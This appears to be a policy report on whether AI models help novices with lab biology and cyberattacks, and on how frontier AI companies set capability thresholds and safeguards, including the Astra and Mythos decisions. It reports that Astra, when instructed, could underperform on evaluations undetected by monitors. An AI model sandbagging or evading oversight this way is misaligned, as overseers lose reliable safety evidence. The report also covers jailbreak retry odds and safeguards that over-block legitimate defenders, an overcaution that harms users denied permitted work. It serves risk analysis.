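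Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that imitated the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

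The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so, compared with five without it. The table gives the results for each task. A ratio above 1 favours the group with AI, and an interval that includes 1 means the difference could be due to chance. Some percentages are calculated from the published ratios and differences.

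| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

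The last interval is wide enough that the models may have cut a novice's chance of completing the core tasks by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The forecasters predicted that 12 percent of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. The results rule out a gap of 15 percentage points, since the upper limit of the 95 percent interval is about 7 points. But they do not rule out that AI more than doubles a novice's chances, as the forecasters expected, because a small chance can more than double while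 rising by only a few points.

#### Partial gains

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps to see how far people got. At every step except the final step of assembling DNA, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5 percent of the others, a statistically significant difference.

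Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the AI models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex laboratory work, but probably gave a modest benefit. They thought people who reached later steps might be more likely to succeed if they had more time.

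This reading is reasonable, but getting further is useful only if the remaining steps are no harder than the earlier ones. In the DNA task, the AI group led at every step except the last, so AI may have helped more people reach a last step that they could not complete.

Producing a dangerous virus from scratch would also be harder than the trial. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a novice could do the whole job.

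### Bad advice or unskilled hands

A common explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that a chatbot can only describe. But Hong and colleagues had expected the need for tacit knowledge to make growing cells hard, and more than half of the people without AI managed it.

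In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later went through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task and found that the AI models were often at fault. The first step was to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which requires only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have done this correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

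The success rate for the work by hand was therefore about 41 percent (12 of 29), rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). If better advice had led all 60 people who ordered materials to the right choice, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choice may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, better models could have a noticeable effect without improving anyone's manual skill.

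AI already helps novices much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Yet the models often did better alone than when novices used them. In a cyberattack, an AI agent can remove the need for a capable user by doing the work itself, but in a laboratory a person or machine still has to handle the samples.

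### What the null result says about newer models

A trial that finds no clear benefit from 2025 models is weak evidence about models from late 2026. RAND's cyber trial became outdated within months. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back Hong's participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better.

No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models appears to have been published. The first trial ran for eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published its results about six months after it ended, so such trials will probably always lag behind the newest models. For now, the evidence comes from narrower tests with mixed results.

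Some evidence suggests that the obstacles are shrinking. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do some biological design work themselves, whereas earlier models could only give instructions. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote programs that told a laboratory robot how to assemble DNA. All three experiments worked after the model corrected errors reported by the robot's software. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 percent, and someone still had to own the robot and supply it with materials. Even so, the result shows that automation can replace some manual laboratory work.

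*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asked models to design complete plans for copying and modifying DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27 percent of the planning tasks, and 14 of the 50 remained unsolved after ten attempts at each. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already understood the experiment would have noticed the mistakes. An expert could discard most of the bad plans before trying them, but a novice would have to run the experiments to learn which plans were wrong.

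For scientists, too, AI has so far been less useful in lab work than in desk work, according to a report by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

Hong's trial is still useful as a baseline and as a record of where novices failed. If a model now gives reliable advice at a step where bad advice stopped many people, testers have a specific reason to repeat that part of the trial. Doing so would cost much less than repeating all of it.

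### The same success rate in two fields

A 10 percent success rate has different implications for a cyberattack and for laboratory work:

| | Cyberattack | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|
| Time for another attempt | Often minutes or hours | Often days or weeks |
| Cost of another attempt | Often a few dollars in computing | Materials, equipment and labour |
| Recognising success | Often automatic | Often needs further tests and judgement |
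| Skill with the hands | None | Considerable, though robots can do some of the work |
| Harm from one success | Usually limited to one organisation and its customers | Potentially very large if a disease spreads |

Zitnik's *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) describes the same contrast in ordinary research. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check huge numbers of ideas at almost no cost, but each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Even routine results can be hard to interpret, because everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks for this reason.

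If an attempt at writing an exploit takes an hour and works 10 percent of the time, an attacker can expect a success after about ten hours. If a laboratory procedure takes three weeks and works equally often, the average wait is 30 weeks, and longer if the person cannot tell which attempt worked. So a 10 percent success rate is already practical for writing exploits but still leaves a serious obstacle in the laboratory.

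The scale of the harm has the opposite effect. Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt ten cyberattacks, 1 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected damage is $10 million, spread over about 100 successful attacks. A single biological attack with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage has the same expected damage, but 99 times out of 100 it causes none.

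Defenders can learn from the first few of the 100 cyberattacks and improve their protection. In the biological case they would probably see no harm, and might conclude that the warning was false. A low success rate in cyberattacks is mainly a warning to prepare for many attacks soon. In biology it leaves more time, but even a small rise in the rate may justify action, because waiting for the first success could be disastrous.

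### A false alarm about phishing

The predicted surge in AI-written phishing did not arrive as expected. Researchers had warned since at least 2018 that language models could automate phishing messages. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people gained access to a model that could write them fluently. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for the surge in two sets of figures. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden fall, and roughly stable numbers into 2024.

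A lack of capability does not explain this well, because several studies had shown that language models could write effective phishing messages.

Weak demand is a better explanation. Writing the message is a small part of a phishing operation, which also needs fake websites, internet addresses, lists of victims and a way to collect the money. Some criminals may not even want better writing. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers deliberately make their messages obviously suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. A more convincing message would attract sceptical people who waste the scammer's time and never pay.

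The fall in phishing in 2023 suggests another limit, the supply of free internet addresses. The Anti-Phishing Working Group attributed the fall to the closure of a programme through which the company Freenom gave addresses away. The closure apparently reduced phishing by more than language models increased it, though it was not a defence against AI. It also makes the figures harder to interpret, because it could have hidden a smaller increase caused by AI.

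The figures count attacks, not the harm each one did. If AI made messages more persuasive, or let criminals write in languages they did not speak, losses could have risen while the number of attacks stayed the same. Criminals may also have adopted the tools slowly, so attacks could have increased after 2024, when the figures end. The prediction of a sudden wave was wrong, but AI may still have affected phishing in ways the figures do not capture.

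The most likely explanation is that language models lowered the cost of work that was already cheap. The agents of 2026 replaced the work of skilled intruders, which was scarce and expensive, and attackers adopted them within weeks of ARTEX's release. Forecasters could have predicted this difference by asking how much of an attacker's time and money went into the work the AI was about to take over.

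## How AI companies act on uncertain test results

A company has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how many of these obstacles will hold. The leading developers decide under safety frameworks, which are published rules for what they will do if tests reveal dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of 12 companies. Most of these companies define dangerous levels of ability and check test results against them.

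### From a threat to a decision

A framework turns a test score into a decision in roughly five steps:

1. The company describes a threat scenario, such as criminals with little training disabling a power grid, and works out which steps those attackers would find hardest.
2. It sets a capability threshold, a level of ability defined in advance at which stronger safeguards are due.
3. It chooses a lower alert level, to give notice that a model is getting close to the threshold.
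4. It tests its models on a schedule, or whenever they have clearly improved.
5. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies the stronger safeguards before releasing it. For the most dangerous abilities, it must do so before continuing development.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges that deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold depends largely on judgement. Thresholds often refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help for attackers without defining either word, and companies have not settled how much evidence is enough.

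OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines automated tests with human judgement. OpenAI runs the tests first, each with a score it has chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A group of senior staff then reviews the results. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as an exercise with human experts or a laboratory study. It then advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

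### How far below the threshold the alert belongs

Models keep improving between tests, so an alert set at the threshold would come too late. Suppose a company expresses its threshold as a time horizon, horizons double every *D* months, and the company tests every *T* months. Between two tests, the horizon grows by a factor of 2<sup>*T*/*D*</sup>. If horizons double every four months and tests are six months apart, the factor is 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8.

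The alert therefore belongs at about 35 percent of the threshold (1/2.8). A model just below this alert at one test will only just reach the threshold by the next. If the alert were higher, a model could go from below the alert to above the threshold with no test in between.

Safeguards also take time to build. If they need another two months, the company has to look eight months ahead, and the alert level drops to a quarter of the threshold. Testing more often allows a higher alert level. With tests every three months and safeguards already built, the company could set the alert at 59 percent of the threshold, which would cause fewer false alarms.

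The alert needs a further margin for measurement error. If a company set its threshold at 40 hours, for example, the alert would be at about 14 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would not have triggered the alert, even though the estimate's 95 percent interval extended to 66 hours, well past the threshold.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company originally called for a fixed sixfold buffer and tests every three months. In October 2024 it dropped the buffer because it could not confidently predict how much further a model had to go, and it extended the interval to six months because three had left too little time for good tests. Anthropic (2026) also admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. Better tests are worth waiting for, but a longer interval needs a larger buffer, because at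 a four-month doubling time, horizons grow 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six.

The calculation assumes steady growth, but results on a single task can jump. If Anthropic had set a threshold of 50 percent and an alert at 18 percent on its Firefox test, Opus 4.6 would not have triggered the alert, because it scored 0.8 percent. The next model scored 72.4 percent. An alert set at the first few confirmed successes would have worked. For tests that a model either passes or fails, intermittent success is often the most useful alert level, because models may go quickly from rarely passing to usually passing.

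### The three companies' current rules

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to this calculation. Its alert thresholds are meant to warn the company if a model might reach a "critical capability level" before the next full assessment. Google can test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress speeds up, but the framework doesn't specify how far below the critical level they should be. When a model triggers an alert, experts assess how close it is to that level and the company draws up a response plan. Google followed this pattern after Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber results, testing more often and speeding up work on protections. If the experts think the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense when an alert was too sensitive, but the company could also do it to avoid acting on an inconvenient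 result.

OpenAI's chosen scores indicate that a model may already have reached the threshold, so they provide no margin by themselves. OpenAI gets that margin from a separate rule, which is to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross the threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

Anthropic's current policy relies on regular reports on the overall risk from the company's models. It has no fixed alert levels and no threshold for cyber abilities.

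| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Cyber thresholds | None | High and Critical | One critical level |
| Biology thresholds | Known weapons; novel weapons | High and Critical | One critical level and a lower "tracked" level |
| Earlier warning | Risk reports every three to six months, and extra analysis of much more capable models | Work on safeguards starts when crossing seems likely | Alert thresholds below each critical level |
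| Inconclusive results | The company explains its uncertainty and argues that the risk is justified | Senior staff can ask for a deeper investigation | Experts assess how close the model is |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Internal governance bodies |

### Proof of danger or proof of safety

A company can wait to add safeguards until tests show that a model is dangerous, or it can add them unless tests rule out the danger. The two policies lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear, when the second policy requires safeguards and the first does not.

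Suppose the threshold is a 20 percent success rate on a cyber range, and the company runs the model ten times. Even if all ten runs fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent, so the result does not rule out the danger. The model would need six successes before every plausible rate was above 20 percent. If it scores anywhere from 0 to 5, a company that waits for proof of danger does nothing, while a company that wants proof of safety adds safeguards.

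The two rules also create different incentives. Under the first, a company that runs few or weak tests is less likely to have to act. Under the second, it can avoid the safeguards only by testing more, and in this example 14 failures in a row would be enough.

The second rule also has a weakness. Once a model passes every available test, the tests can't rule anything out, so the rule always requires action. Anthropic came close to this in February 2026 with its threshold for models that automate AI research. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it liked. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

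### The first precautionary decisions, in biology

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 allowed a model's release only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability threshold or Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. A model close to the threshold therefore needed the safeguards even if nobody had shown that it had crossed the threshold.

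That month, Anthropic applied the stronger protections, known as ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. Gentic.news notes that the company was still uncertain about the threshold when it did so. The protections include automatic filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways past the filters, and tighter security.

OpenAI took a similar course. In June 2025, its models were approaching the High level in biology, at which a model can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and work with outside experts. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

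The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, run that summer, found no clear benefit to novices from the models of the time. The two decisions may therefore have been false alarms, although the trial was too small to tell. If so, they did little harm, because Anthropic now treats several of its models as having reached the lower biology threshold, and by the time it began doing so it had more than a year of experience with the safeguards.

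### Astra

OpenAI's Critical level for cyber abilities is much more demanding than its High level. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called this threshold extremely high. An OpenAI model first reached it less than 17 months after the framework came out.

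On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It began moving work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted network and tool access, strengthened the protection of the model's files, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new rules.

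**Slower training (August 18).** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, prompted by both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This applies the "cannot rule out" rule to a single alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

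OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for Astra's final classification as Critical on September 1. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, all disclosed between June and August. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In exercises led by experts, it built a complete attack on a well-protected browser and escaped the sandbox. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

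This is strong evidence of ability, but the published exercises cover only one browser and one operating system, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. If not, the September decision was also partly precautionary. AISI's later tests support that decision, since Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and later to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who is refused can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of succeeding, ten attempts would give a 59 percent chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore adds filters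 outside the model and makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts that look risky, which should make retrying less useful.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to underperform deliberately in evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors catching it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show whether Astra would do this uninstructed. If a model did, a low score would no longer be good evidence that it was safe.

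By acting on August 7, OpenAI gained 25 days to prepare before it was confident that the model was Critical. It needed that time because the 2025 framework contained no safeguards for Critical models and only required the company to halt development until it had specified some. Within a few weeks, OpenAI therefore wrote the standard, judged that it had met it, and restarted its largest training run on August 28.

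### Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced a similar decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when its policy had no threshold for cyber capabilities. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model to the public. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could get an equally capable model.

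Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, the tools that feed a program millions of random inputs to make it crash. Security experts once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but they became a standard way to make software safer. Carlini and colleagues are less confident about the transition, when attackers could gain the advantage if developers release AI models carelessly.

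When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model had found thousands of apparently serious flaws, and developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of them. People had to check each report before sending it on, to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who maintain free software. In a sample of 198 reports, human experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model 89 percent of the time.

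The head start was probably short. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as Mythos Preview a month earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply a larger gap of about four months. Anthropic's rules allow up to 135 days, or about four and a half months, between reporting a flaw and publishing the details, so on either measure a rival may have caught up before the first round of repairs was complete. The programme also could not protect against the simpler attacks of autumn 2026, most of which relied on weak passwords and careless settings.

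### The higher biology threshold

Anthropic's second biology threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world with the necessary skills. Nobody can safely test this from beginning to end, so the company has to judge from narrower tests and expert opinion.

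Anthropic has judged that three models in a row had not crossed the threshold, with varying confidence. In June 2026, it described this judgement as much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and kept the existing biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for general use. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

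The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden change. The jumps on the Firefox test and Zero Energy give good reason for this doubt. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* adds that Anthropic's newest automated test for the higher threshold appeared to date from May, before Mythos 5's release. The review recommends new tests developed with outsiders, more tests with human participants and independent assessments of the risk.

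According to gentic.news, Anthropic applied the protections for both biology thresholds to Mythos 5, although it concluded that the model had crossed only the lower one. The company acted because it could not confidently rule out the danger. gentic.news argues that a single final threshold encourages a conclusion of "not crossed", because uncertain evidence counts as a no, and that intermediate warning levels would encourage more caution. Google has taken a step in that direction with its "tracked" level, which covers weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm, but it has no such level for cyberattacks.

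### Companies grade themselves

All three companies decide for themselves whether a model they want to sell is too dangerous to release. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, finds that Anthropic's policy still relies largely on the company's own reporting. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. No judgement about biology makes a review compulsory, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for one.

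Anthropic replies that no established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review, so it is treating the reviews as an experiment. It shows the full reports to at least 200 employees and pays for a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures. OpenAI said in August that it would have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra.

The delay to Astra and the limited release of Mythos Preview show that companies sometimes act against their immediate commercial interests. But the companies chose to announce these cases, and outsiders cannot know how often a company saw a worrying result and explained it away.

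### Thresholds can move

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with plans that it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations that it will not commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that people had relied on in making important decisions. GovAI worries that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but would rather a company be honest about what it will do than make a promise it may not keep.

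Competition can affect the other frameworks too. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. Google also considers whether similar models with weaker protections are already available. Each company may be right to reason this way, but if they all do, the least protected model lowers the standard for everyone.

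The timing of changes to safety rules can also look suspicious. Anthropic revised its definition of the higher biology threshold on May 26, shortly before it made its "much less clear" judgement about Mythos 5. It said the new wording described the threat better. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, when Astra might already have reached the Critical level. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. Neither case proves that commercial pressure caused the change, and a company that never revised its rules would soon be using outdated ones. A company could address the suspicion by judging its next model under both the old and new definitions and publishing both results.

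### Defenders lose useful tools

Safeguards against attackers also block legitimate work, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt long tasks, and even work unrelated to security. In biology, thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the range of questions that Fable 5 hands to an older model as "sometimes comically" broad.

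When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate users. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a filter blocks 99 percent of attackers and 1 percent of everyone else. It will block about 100 legitimate users for every attacker. That may be justified if the attacker could start an epidemic, but not if the attacker could only deface a website.

OpenAI says it expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and that it will adjust them as it learns. Both companies also offer vetted users fuller access. This works well for large security teams, but a hospital with one computer technician is less likely to apply, and attackers who use open-weight models don't need approval.

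## When governments and defenders should act

Safeguards on a closed model protect the public only until attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, usually from an open-weight model. Governments and defenders therefore need to know how long they have before that happens and how long their preparations will take.

### A timing rule

Let *R* be the expected time until a model can do a dangerous task reliably, *A* the further time until attackers obtain such a model, and *T* the time a response takes. Defenders should begin the response when:

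*R* + *A* ≤ *T*

Until then, *R* + *A* − *T* is their slack, the longest they can wait and still finish in time.

Suppose forecasters expect reliability in 8 months and wide access 4 to 7 months later. Attackers would have the ability in 12 to 15 months, so a response that takes 12 months would leave 0 to 3 months of slack. The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption is wrong.

| Assumption | Attackers have the ability in | Slack for the response |
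|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 12 to 15 months | 0 to 3 months |
| Reliability takes 2 months | 6 to 9 months | 3 to 6 months late |
| Reliability takes 16 months | 20 to 23 months | 8 to 11 months |
| Attackers steal the model as soon as it is reliable | 8 months | 4 months late |
| Access takes 6 to 10 months | 14 to 18 months | 2 to 6 months |
| The response takes 18 months | 12 to 15 months | 3 to 6 months late |

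The time to reliability is usually the hardest term to estimate. If the doubling time is 8 months instead of 4, an 8-month forecast becomes a 16-month one. But models became reliable on the Firefox test in about two months, and Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying he had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer".

Using averages can also let defenders start too late. If reliability is equally likely to take 2, 8 or 14 months, the average is 8. With an access delay of 5.5 months and a 12-month response, the rule gives 1.5 months of slack. But there is a one-in-three chance that attackers will have the ability in 7.5 months, and then even a response that starts today will finish 4.5 months late. Defenders who can't accept that risk should plan for the earliest date instead of the average.

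"Reliable" must also mean reliable enough for the attack in question. Criminals who write exploits offline or attack thousands of targets can use a tool that usually fails, so for them *R* may already be zero.

### How long before attackers have access

In July 2026, AISI published an estimate of the access delay, based on which older closed models recent open-weight models could match. On 70 isolated cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This meant defenders had lost two or three months of preparation time.

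This estimate is based on two models and a few ranges. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the isolated tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model of its time. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading models across all the abilities it measured.

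CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. That is compatible with AISI's result. GLM-5.2 could match February's best model and still be well behind June's, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large gains in between. AISI said its estimate could not show whether open-weight models would repeat those gains on the same schedule.

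Officials have nevertheless used the delay to forecast when open-weight models will catch up. Figueiredo (2026) reports that in June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open-weight models might be only 5 to 7 months behind. Help Net Security reports that after the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cited a delay of 4 to 6 months and expected open-weight models to reach similar cyber abilities during 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight equivalent between early January and early April. Haigh's vaguer date is wiser because little evidence supports the estimate.

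Some attackers may get a capability almost as soon as it appears in a closed model, without waiting for an open-weight model that has it. A state may steal the closed model's weights or train its own model, and a criminal may get past the closed model's safeguards.

Price also affects access. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts would not help if V4-Pro always stopped at the same step.

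### How long a response takes

Some responses take days. CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* reports that in June 2026 CISA, the US cyber defence agency, cut the deadline for government officials to deal with serious flaws to three days, citing AI. Even three days may be too slow, because the NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between a flaw's announcement and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further.

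Old equipment takes much longer to secure. ITPro describes energy companies that still depend on systems that weren't designed to be connected to the internet. Some of these systems are hard to patch or can't run modern protections, so their owners have to isolate or replace them.

Changing the encryption used across a country takes years. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports that about 70 percent of UK internet traffic already has protection against future quantum computers, which could break many older encryption methods. The remaining work includes the internal networks of some very large organisations. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, compared the task to preparing the world's computers for the year 2000. The NCSC wants organisations with especially valuable data or critical systems to finish by January 2031. In the United States, an executive order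 moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

New laws can take just as long. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later.

The table compares these times with the 12 to 15 months in the earlier example. Most are deadlines, which organisations may miss.

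| Response | Time | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies deal with a serious flaw | 3 days | About 12 to 15 months |
| Anthropic and OpenAI change their own encryption | Up to 7 months | At least 5 to 8 months |
| The most exposed UK organisations change theirs | About 4 years | About 3 years late |
| The EU proposes, passes and starts enforcing AI rules | 5 years 3 months | About 4 years late |

Long projects can help before they are complete. A hospital that needs four years to replace its old equipment might disconnect the most exposed machines in the first week. Defenders should therefore apply the rule to each part of a response separately.

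### The costs of acting early and late

Delay allows damage that earlier action would have prevented. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports an NCSC estimate that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations almost $20 billion a year. If a measure prevented 1 percent of that, each month of delay in adopting it would cost them about $16 million.

An early response may waste money, block legitimate work or leave people with rules for a threat that never arrives. Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to act on later warnings.

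Defenders can compare these costs much as attackers decide whether an attempt is worthwhile. If a measure costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the chance that it will be needed is greater than *C*/*L*. For a company that could lose $5 million to an intruder, stronger login checks that cost $50,000 are worthwhile if the chance is above 1 percent, and replacing an old control system for $2 million is worthwhile if it is above 40 percent.

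The login checks are an even better investment than this suggests, because they also stop human attackers and so would be useful even if the warning about AI were wrong.

Governments need less evidence to justify a measure they can reverse. For example, a restriction might cost $1 million a month for two years and prevent $30 million of damage if the threat is real. If the government can't lift it early, the restriction costs $24 million whether or not the threat is real, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a real threat exceeds 80 percent. If the government can learn within three months that the threat is false and lift the restriction then, a false alarm costs only $3 million, while a correct warning still brings a net benefit of $6 million. The restriction is then worthwhile if the chance exceeds one in three.

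Governments find these harms harder to compare than companies do, because a restriction mainly harms other people. If officials block a model, researchers and foreign businesses lose a useful tool, while the officials may face more criticism for an attack than for the lost work. This is another reason to require stronger evidence for broad restrictions and to set an end date for them.

A developer can't undo the release of an open-weight model. Delaying the release by a few weeks for testing is easy to reverse, so it needs less evidence than a ban.

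### The evidence dilemma

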